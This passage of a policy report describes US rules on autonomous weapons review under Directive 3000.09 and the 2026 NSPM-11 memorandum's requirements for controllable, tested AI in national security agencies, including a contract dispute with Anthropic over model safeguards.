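Many weapons don't need the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so a weapon that is technically able to pick its own targets can still qualify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the military has fielded some such weapons under this exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing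 requirements. The directive excludes cyber capabilities entirely, so a military version of Heron wouldn't have to go through any of these stages.

According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It's hard to tell from this whether commanders were avoiding autonomous weapons or classifying them as something else. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover the section on testing.

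### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires the systems these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "robustness" as maintaining "a level of performance", which it doesn't specify, in varied circumstances, including some the system wasn't designed for.

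The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. By 3 September, OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that matched M-25-21 where appropriate. By 3 October, the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Two White House officials review these methods before they are published. Publication is required only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum also replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which set a target of testing at least two frontier models before release.

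Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes test results more useful, because the version in use is more likely to be the one the testers examined. The requirement could also delay fixes for newly discovered weaknesses, unless the contract allows urgent repairs.

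The condition followed a dispute over who controls a model's safeguards. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The changes would have removed safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's general principles into contract requirements. A contract could include the error rates and sample sizes that the directives omit, though the public might not be able to read the contract.

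NSPM-11 also gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. By early December no revision was public, so it was unclear whether the senior reviews and the retesting rules would remain.
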